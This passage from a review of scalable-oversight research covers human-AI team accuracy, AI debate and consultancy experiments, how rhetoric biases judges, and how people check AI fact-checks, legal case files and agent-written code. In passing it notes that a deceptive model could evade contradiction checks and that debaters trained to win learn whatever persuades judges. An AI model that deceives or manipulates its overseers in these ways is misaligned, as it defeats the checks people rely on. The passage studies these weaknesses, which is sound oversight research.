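Participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model. A rough calculation shows that they could have gained this much without recognising any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't have answered themselves. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 57.2% right. If they copy the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, their score rises to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%. The close match with the participants' actual score is partly luck, since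 people often half-know an answer and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard.

Recchia and colleagues' evidence is that shorter conversations went with better answers. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The gap was larger in a replication with a stronger model (3.6 against 5.8 messages). These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because people who were checking answers carefully would probably also talk longer about hard questions. Recording each person's answer before they consulted the model would have helped separate the two explanations.

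Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where participants couldn't already know the answers and didn't have time to read the story. That makes the QuALITY result better evidence that people can get reliable information from an unreliable model. However, participants could search the story for the passage that the model quoted, and overseers don't always have a text like that to check against.

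Answering the questions you know helps less as models learn more. In the calculation above, the gain over the model is the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate, or about 18 points. If the model were right 95% of the time, the gain would be about 2 points. It would be zero if the model made mistakes only on questions that the person couldn't answer either.

### Questions that people could not answer alone

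Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and asked each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants, who could not search the web, gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The model they used was almost certainly GPT-3.5. The preprint names GPT-4 when it introduces this experiment, but its method section and the 2026 conference version both name GPT-3.5.

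Participants got 55% right alone and 71% right with the model, less than the 75% the model got alone. They correctly answered 72 (about 38%) of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. Given their overall score of 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the 576 questions the model had got right. They therefore gained 72 correct answers by departing from the model's original answer and lost roughly 100.

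Even the 38% overstates how often participants noticed an error. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the correct answer when the participant asked. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the questions the model had got wrong, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent or one that is skilled at deception.

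Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before they questioned it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Those who read the arguments did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the questions it had got right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

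The people who saw both arguments were better at catching the model's mistakes but had worse Brier scores. Confidently accepting the model's answers gives a fairly good Brier score when the model is right three times out of four. A tester who looked only at Brier scores would have preferred the other group.

### Research that adds confidence but not accuracy

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, research raised 106 freelancers' confidence even in GPT-4's wrong answers. Half of the freelancers also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help them check its answer. This half got 73% of answers right, the others got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. The suggestions may have failed to help partly because they weren't very good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

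Many participants said they became more confident because they found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding no contradiction is good evidence if a search would usually expose a mistake. But these people had about 20 minutes to research an unfamiliar subject, so they could easily have found nothing whether the answer was right or wrong. Their failure to find a problem should have changed their confidence only slightly.

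The preprint also reports on ten people who did the research without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group and 4 to 6 points in the others. Anyone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so deference would explain the narrower spread by raising weak participants' scores and lowering those of strong ones. But the group without AI output was very small, and people were not assigned to it at random.

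These experiments used simple kinds of help and questions with only two options, so more advanced methods might do better. In the conference version, Recchia and colleagues say they know of no public test with human judges in which such a method beat showing people an answer that a frontier model had chosen and argued for.

### Other combinations of people and AI

This difficulty also arises outside chatbots. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that *READY or Not* cites, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two when people made decisions, and better when they created content. The combination tended to beat both when people were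 better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. That last result is a bad sign for scalable oversight, which is meant for cases in which the model is better than the person.

Vaccaro and colleagues included experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems tested came before nearly all of today's models. In the studies from 2022 and 2023, the person and the AI together did neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the better of the two alone. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well people will do with a current model, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding a person helps.

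A reanalysis of the same research, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argues that most of the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. People and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone when people saw the AI's explanations and also learned whether the answers were right, but tended to do worse when people saw explanations and never learned the outcome. The studies also differed in other ways, so testing whether feedback explains the difference requires experiments that vary it directly.

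Feedback doesn't seem to explain the success of the 2022 experiment. Bowman and colleagues told participants the correct answer each time, but the participants' accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the questions.

### What a fair comparison reports

A fair relative test reports the scores of the person alone, the model alone and the two together, and splits the results by whether the model was right. Comparing the joint score with the person's unaided score shows whether the AI helps, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their unaided score by always following a more accurate AI. Beating the AI's own score is harder. In the earlier face-matching studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews, people with AI help were never more accurate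 than the AI alone.

The tester should use the same questions for all three scores, or assign questions at random, and should say how they prompted the model. People usually can't give their own first answer when the output is long, so in that case "the person alone" has to mean their verdict on the output without AI help in checking it. The tester should also say whether "the model alone" means accepting every output or using the model's own verdicts.

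Without separate scores for faulty and sound outputs, two very different overseers can look the same. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 outputs right, someone who accepts them all scores 95%. Someone who catches 30 of the 50 faulty outputs but rejects 30 of the 950 sound ones also scores 95%. The first person adds nothing, while the second cuts the share of faults among accepted outputs from 5% to about 2.1%.

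Readers can also use the split to estimate the result for a model with a different error rate. The 192 participants who questioned GPT-3.5 were right about 38% of the time when it was wrong and 82% of the time when it was right. At those rates, participants would score about 60% with a model that was wrong half the time, ten points better than accepting every answer. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 80%, 15 points worse than accepting every answer. The rates would probably change somewhat, because people trust a model more when they know it is usually right. Still, the same behaviour could look like successful oversight or harmful interference depending on how often the model is wrong.

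## Measuring people who judge AI debates

When someone judges AI outputs with help, the score depends on both the person and the procedure. The 192 people who questioned GPT-3.5 would probably have scored differently with another model, or with a limit of two questions each. Researchers should therefore report which model helped, its instructions, the length of the exchange and whether the judge could ask questions.

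Debate is the best-known procedure of this kind. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an answer could still recognise it when an opposing AI system pointed it out.

### Debate and consultancy step by step

A typical debate test works like this:

1. The experimenter chooses a question with two possible answers and knows which is right.
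2. Two AI debaters, often copies of the same model, each get one answer to defend.
3. In each round, both debaters write a short argument. In a simultaneous debate, neither sees the other's argument until the round is over. In a sequential debate, one debater replies to the other within the round.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the arguments and picks an answer, often with a confidence rating.
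5. The experimenter compares the judge's choice with the ground truth.

In consultancy, there is only one AI system. The experimenter assigns it the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong answer in the other half. It argues for that answer, the judge asks questions, and after the last round the judge decides. (In open consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues used, the model chooses which answer to defend.)

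Experimenters use consultancy as a comparison because both procedures give the judge arguments from a capable model. If judges do better with debate, the improvement seems to come from the second advocate.

### Why the comparison is disputed

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judges' accuracy under consultancy is the wrong measure, because it depends heavily on how often the consultant defends the right answer. Suppose a careful judge agrees with the consultant 80% of the time when the consultant is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, while a gullible judge always agrees. The gullible judge will be more accurate whenever the consultant is right more than two-thirds of the time.

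| | Consultant right 50% of the time | Consultant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 60% correct | 76% correct |
| Gullible judge | 50% correct | 90% correct |

If the model chooses which answer to argue for and is usually right, a judge who believes everything it writes will score very well without checking any of it. Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a free choice, argued for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems.

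Assigning the answers at random removes this advantage, but it makes consultancy too easy to beat, because a consultancy judge sees a case for the right answer only half the time, while a debate judge always sees one. Sudhir and colleagues, crediting Kenton and colleagues (2024), point out that a win for debate then shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. It doesn't show that debate is better than letting the judge read a textbook for ten minutes.

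Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy could therefore grow as models improve, even if judges got no better at judging debates.

Comparing debate with an unaided judge has a different drawback. If the debaters can read a document that the judge can't, some of the improvement may come just from the information the judge gains about the document.

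### The agent score difference

Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. They call this the agent score difference (ASD), where the agent is the AI system that makes the argument:

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after the agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after the agent has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they don't have to add up to 1.

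If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29, so the agent scores slightly better by being honest. If the judge gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the agent defends, the ASD is 0 and honesty makes no difference to the agent's score. A negative ASD means that the agent scores better by lying.

In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent. A judge who gives 0.8 to the right answer must give 0.2 to the wrong one, so the ASD is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The ASD therefore measures the same thing as the judge's score in this case, but not under consultancy, which is why Sudhir and colleagues think earlier comparisons of debate and consultancy were mistaken.

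The formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a judge who gives 0.08 to true answers and 0.06 to false ones also has an ASD of 0.29, despite rejecting nearly everything. Testers should report both probabilities next to the ASD, just as they should report both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version based on Brier scores, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The judge scored 1.24 with no help and 1.23 after reading a single argument for one side. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37. Debate looks about four times as good as consultancy, but only slightly better than no help at all.

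These scores measure an AI judge, and people might do better or worse when they question a consultant. The method also instructs a model to lie and assumes that it lies as a dishonest model would. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work look at the worst scores a procedure produces as well as the average.

### Judges who could not read the text

Early experiments with human judges, reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), mostly used the QuALITY stories, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used longer exchanges about a hidden text, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy.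 *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more, and that selecting for persuasive debaters raised judges' accuracy further.

Debaters in this kind of test can support their claims with quotations that the experimenter has verified. A judge who sees a verified quotation from the story learns something they could not have known, and has good reason to believe it. A quotation would help much less with a proof that the judge can read in full but can't follow.

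*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges and included tasks where the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these tasks did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate may therefore help little when the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't.

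### Recording beliefs before the debate

Carro and colleagues tested people without a hidden text and recorded their beliefs beforehand. Recording those beliefs makes it possible to distinguish people who corrected their answer because of the debate from people who already knew it.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. The researchers drew the true statements from reliable sources, but no experts in these fields checked them.

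The researchers recruited participants online and told them not to look anything up. Participants first gave their view on a general claim, such as whether anyone has ever built a supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, they either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or spent three rounds questioning a single copy that had an assigned answer, and then they answered again. Each person took part in only one session. The researchers wanted about half the people to start with the wrong general belief, and sometimes removed responses at random to get there.

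After exclusions, the study had 507 human judgements. The p-values below are corrected for the number of tests the researchers ran. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if the procedure had no effect.

| Procedure | People or groups | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
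| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The number of people who changed their minds is more informative than the totals. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (35%), while only four of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one (11%). After consultancy, 16 of 39 people switched from wrong to right (41%) and 18 of 41 from right to wrong (44%). Consultancy changed more minds than debate, but it was about as likely to move people to the wrong answer as to the right one. Average confidence still rose by 16 points after consultancy, compared with ten after debate.

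The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates the effect, because this group's accuracy happened to start unusually low. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates in the same way before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and four points after the reading. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain, and with this many people it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even after reading the debates, people still answered about four in ten of these two-option questions incorrectly.

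The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The changes in their scores differ by about 19 points, with a rough margin of 17 points either way. The procedures also differed in more than the number of advocates, since people questioned the consultant but only read the debates.

An overall score also depends on how many people start out with a misconception. Among the 92 people in the main debate group, those with the right general belief improved from 62% to 70%, and those with the wrong one improved from 20% to 44%. A sample of only people with the wrong belief would therefore have gained 24 points and still ended up below chance.

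Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, though their study does not establish this. After a debate on one question, 58.4% of people correctly answered a different question on the same topic, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the original question again. But the adjusted p-value is 1.0, and the 95% interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so these people might have done no better than guessing.

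### Votes, discussion and confidence

Carro and colleagues formed the groups in the voting results afterwards, by combining the votes of three people who had read the same debate but never met as a group. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave the highest accuracy in the study, 65.3%. Only two more groups were right than under simple majority voting, so the experiment is poor evidence that weighting helps. In 36 of the groups, most members had started with the wrong general belief, and these groups reached only 44% accuracy even with weighting.

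Discussion did not help either. The 127 people who discussed the debate in small groups were 63.0% accurate beforehand and 62.2% accurate afterward, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Still, people's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time. An organisation could accept only these verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but only 28% of the verdicts reached that level.

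### AI judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. When not told to hold a particular belief, the larger models got about 85% to 93% right before reading a debate, probably because they had learned the facts in training. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and three other large models did not clearly change. A small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

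The researchers then instructed the AI judges to hold the right or the wrong general belief, to make them more like the human participants. With the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its view may have been following the first instruction.

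With instructed beliefs, small models were far more accurate when the argument for the true statement came first. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this effect. An average over both orders can therefore hide the fact that a judge mostly picks whichever argument comes first, so testers should report the results for each order.

### When rhetoric moves the verdict

Judges may also respond to features of an argument that are unrelated to its truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one debate each about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one debater also used rhetoric that targeted a known bias in human judgement. This was sometimes the debater making the true accusation and sometimes the other.

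The rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side used the rhetoric and 49.7% of the time when the other side did. The average shift is half the gap between those rates, not a gain over ordinary debates. In ordinary debates, people chose the first speaker's side 70.8% of the time, so the rhetoric gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker nothing. However, only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so this difference between the speakers may not be real.

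Liu and colleagues tested four types of rhetoric. The estimated effects for each type ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. With about 75 people per type, the study was too small to establish an effect of this size for any one type, so we can't tell from it which types work, or whether some work better than others.

The researchers had also screened the debates on six AI judges, keeping a debate with this rhetoric only if it moved at least one judge towards the side that used it and moved none away. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of such rhetoric in general. But training debaters to win also selects for whatever persuades the judge, so an unscreened sample might understate the problem in training.

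A bigger weakness is that there were only four stories. The reported interval allows for variation between participants but not between stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. This difference could come from a bias towards the first speaker, differences between the stories, or both, because each story kept the same order throughout and some stories were much harder than others. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another.

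Measuring only accuracy would have missed the effect of the rhetoric. Judges were right 51% to 52% of the time with or without it, because it helped the true side in some debates and the false side in others.

People were also poor at noticing the rhetoric. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a debate with the rhetoric reported some bias in the arguments, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary debate. Treating these as a catch rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of only about 0.17. The 88 people who correctly named the side that used the rhetoric chose that side less often than others did (48% against 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, but people who had already decided against a side may also have been more willing to call it biased. Experience judging debates did not reliably protect people against the rhetoric.

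### Separating correction from persuasion

The two experiments are compatible, because a debate can give people facts that correct a mistake while the same people also favour an argument for its style. In the first experiment, the debater on the true side had better evidence. It could mention that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while its opponent had to argue that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist. In the detective debates, both sides had to use the same facts from the story, and the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had most often suspected. This may be why judges of those debates did little better than guessing. It may also be why high confidence did not indicate accuracy, since judges who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

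Neither experiment can show how much of a debate's benefit would remain if the side arguing for the false answer used rhetoric. Carro and colleagues, who recorded people's answers before the debate, did not vary the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues did, but they didn't ask for an answer beforehand, so they can't tell whether their debates corrected anyone. Subtracting 8.6 points from the ten-point gain would be meaningless because the two figures come from different questions and different debates.

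A tester could measure both effects by recording everyone's first answer and then randomly assigning people to different versions of the same debates. Another group would answer twice without reading a debate, because people sometimes change their minds anyway. Suppose everyone starts at 45% and the final results are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| What people read between their two answers | Right afterwards |
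|---|---|
| No debate | 46% |
| Ordinary debate | 58% |
| Debate with rhetoric on the true side only | 66% |
| Debate with rhetoric on the false side only | 49% |
| Debate with rhetoric on both sides | 57% |

The ordinary debate improves people's verdicts by 12 points (58 − 46). The rhetoric moves verdicts by 8.5 points, half the difference between 66% and 49%. When only the dishonest side uses it, the debate helps by just three points (49 − 46). A developer who can't stop debaters from learning such rhetoric should expect only that smaller gain. The last row matters too, because training would reward both debaters for using whatever wins.

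Estimating each percentage to within five points would take about 385 independent judgements per row, or more than 1,900 in total. The differences between rows would have wider margins of error. The tester would also need several dozen questions, with each side speaking first in half the debates on every question.

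## What people catch in facts, case files, code and agents' work

Outside debate experiments, people who check AI outputs usually have to find the evidence themselves, because they rarely have an opposing debater to point out the flaws. Where they look depends on the kind of work. A fact-checker searches the web, a court clerk reads a case file, and a programmer runs tests that nobody has run yet. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to notice that the agent skipped a step.

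### Factual claims

Even a single sentence can take some work to check. Jain and colleagues give the example that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. To confirm it, a person has to find out how much vitamin C strawberries contain and how much an adult needs. The researchers measured how well people check sentences like this, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as correct.

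The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and did not select them for skill at checking facts. Participants could search the web, and 75.1% of their verdicts were right. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, chose quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict, and 87.7% of its verdicts were right. Majority votes among several participants were more accurate than individual verdicts, but less accurate than the AI (80.6%, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix).

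People did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. To measure confidence, the researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and calculated the share of the remaining verdicts that agreed. This share was 62% or less on 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict among people was right on 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, which is 1.6 percentage points higher than the AI alone, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

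The method worked because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on these sentences. It did better than Shi and colleagues' rules for choosing between human and AI answers, which gained nothing on average. But Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the gain is less likely to be a fluke.

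The method cannot catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The reported accuracies imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them, which no person would see. The sentences people see are harder than average, so an organisation that divides the work this way should test its overseers on low-confidence sentences rather than on a sample of all sentences.

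Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI's research could help people judge the sentences the AI was unsure about, even though its own verdicts on them were worse than people's. They gave nine groups different kinds of help and a tenth group none, with about 72 people in each. The results for three of the groups follow.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
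|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper's text does not give the 45%, but it follows from the other figures. With only two possible verdicts, 45% is worse than guessing. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Showing people only search results and quotations was the one kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They had to reach their own conclusion, and a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

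Bridgers, one of the researchers, says in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that when people do worse with help than alone on cases the AI gets wrong, it is a sign of over-trust. The last row of the table shows this pattern, and the small overall gain in that row could be due to chance.

Showing people two full AI reports, one for each verdict, neither misled nor helped them (64.9% accuracy). They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored much of it. Offering some people double pay for getting at least 80% right did not clearly raise overall accuracy, and people still followed the AI's wrong verdicts.

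In another experiment with search results and quotations, majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement. By the last round, people without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer helped. On the low-confidence sentences, adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Testers therefore can't assume that help which works for beginners will still work once they have had some practice.

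All these figures combine accurate and inaccurate sentences. Jain and colleagues report neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many false sentences these people would let through.

### Case files

Court clerks have to decide from the documents in the file, whereas fact-checkers can search the web. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt-collection cases. When they don't respond, the company claiming the debt can ask for a default judgment, which is a ruling in its favour without a trial. Nobody is there to argue that the company's documents are defective, so court staff have to check them. They have about four minutes per case, and the average file is about 55 pages.

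*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI assistant helps people review default judgment cases. The assistant uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to find relevant passages, indicates whether the case meets each legal requirement, and cites quotations and tables from the file. The documents come from companies that buy debts, so the study measures how well people check other people's paperwork with AI help, although those with the assistant also had to judge its recommendations.

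The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, either with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case. The comparison uses 204 reviews from each group. Three trained research assistants independently marked each case, and the majority answer served as ground truth.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts on each requirement. The last column, calculated from the number of defects, is the score a checker would get by accepting everything.

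| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proven and recent enough | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Debtor's address proven | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Balance proven for when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
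| Chain of owners of the debt proven | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt shown | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration included | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Average | | 88% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Students with the assistant did clearly better than students alone and spent about 26% less time on each requirement. They scored about one point higher than the assistant alone, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was more than chance. Their average accuracy of 94% only matched the score for accepting everything, so it means little when defects are this rare. The last two requirements had no defects, so the test can't show whether anyone would have caught one.

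Students alone caught 8 of the 11 defects that should have ruled out a default judgment, and students with the assistant caught 9. Students alone caught 11 of the 18 mismatched amounts that should have reduced the judgment, and students with the assistant caught 17. For minor defects that the company could correct, the number caught rose from 38 to 39 out of 44. Only the increase for mismatched amounts is large, and all three increases are based on few cases.

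For minor defects, the assistant's main benefit was fewer false alarms. Students alone rejected 31% of the cases that had no minor defect, and students with the assistant rejected 18%. When students checked the date of the last payment, only 41% of their rejections were justified without the assistant, compared with 57% with it. A court using these reviewers would therefore still have to recheck many sound cases.

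The date of the last payment may have been hard partly because a reader has to find it in the complaint, match it to evidence in another document, and work out whether the four-year time limit has passed. Even the trained research assistants often disagreed about it. Before the researchers added a third opinion, pairs of research assistants agreed on 88% of cases. Some of the students' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the ground truth.

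The students probably did better than court staff do in practice. In a random sample of cases in which a company had requested a default judgment, six had defects serious enough to rule it out, but the court had rejected none of the requests on those grounds. The students had more than twice as much time per case and a checklist of what to look for. But court staff often have months of experience, so the assistant's effect on their work could be larger or smaller.

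### Code

Programmers who review an agent's code usually have no checklist of likely defects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a third of the tasks had a silent defect, and in another third the supplied checks failed and a comment explained why. The interface accepted only solutions that passed the checks, so participants had little chance to overlook a visible failure. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

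One task was to write a program that adds up a customer's charges and subtracts refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Running it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, since the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed it. In the hardest task, the program was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. To find this by testing, a programmer had to try two classes where one ended exactly when the next began. Only one of 12 people fixed it.

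The researchers recorded how far people got with each of the 71 silent defects.

| Step | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more defects do not fit this sequence, because people fixed them without a test aimed at the task. The largest loss, 23 cases, came between the first two steps, where people did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. Counting those four as catches would raise the catch rate from 39% to 45%, so a tester has to decide in advance whether an overseer must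 repair a defect or only report it.

Participants fixed more defects in the second round, although they did extra checks about as often (in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second). The share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. Some said that seeing their first results had made them expect traps. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, tested it, and found the defect.

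Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. These ratings were mainly useful for comparing tasks done by the same person, since programmers who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

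Counting people's actions would not have worked well either. When people fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they failed to fix one. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual inputs. An employer who measured oversight by keystrokes could penalise the most careful reviewers.

The study does not report how often people changed correct code or called it faulty, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The six tasks were also short and their defects were planted, so the 39% may not apply to a large project with natural errors.

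Earlier research looked at whether AI could help reviewers find the bugs. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built AI critics that found more of them than paid reviewers did, but critics that found more real bugs also tended to report more imaginary ones. According to Jain and colleagues, people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

Since then, coding agents have taken over more of the work, including running tests and correcting their own code. Reviewers now often have to judge the tests as well as the program. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaufman and colleagues, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true when a program runs. If reviewers can't tell a good assertion from a bad one, passing tests may falsely reassure them.

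### Agents' work

A reviewer can test a program by running it again with different inputs, but when an agent has spent ten minutes searching the web, the reviewer has its answer and a long record of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent controls a web browser while the user watches or reads its log. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

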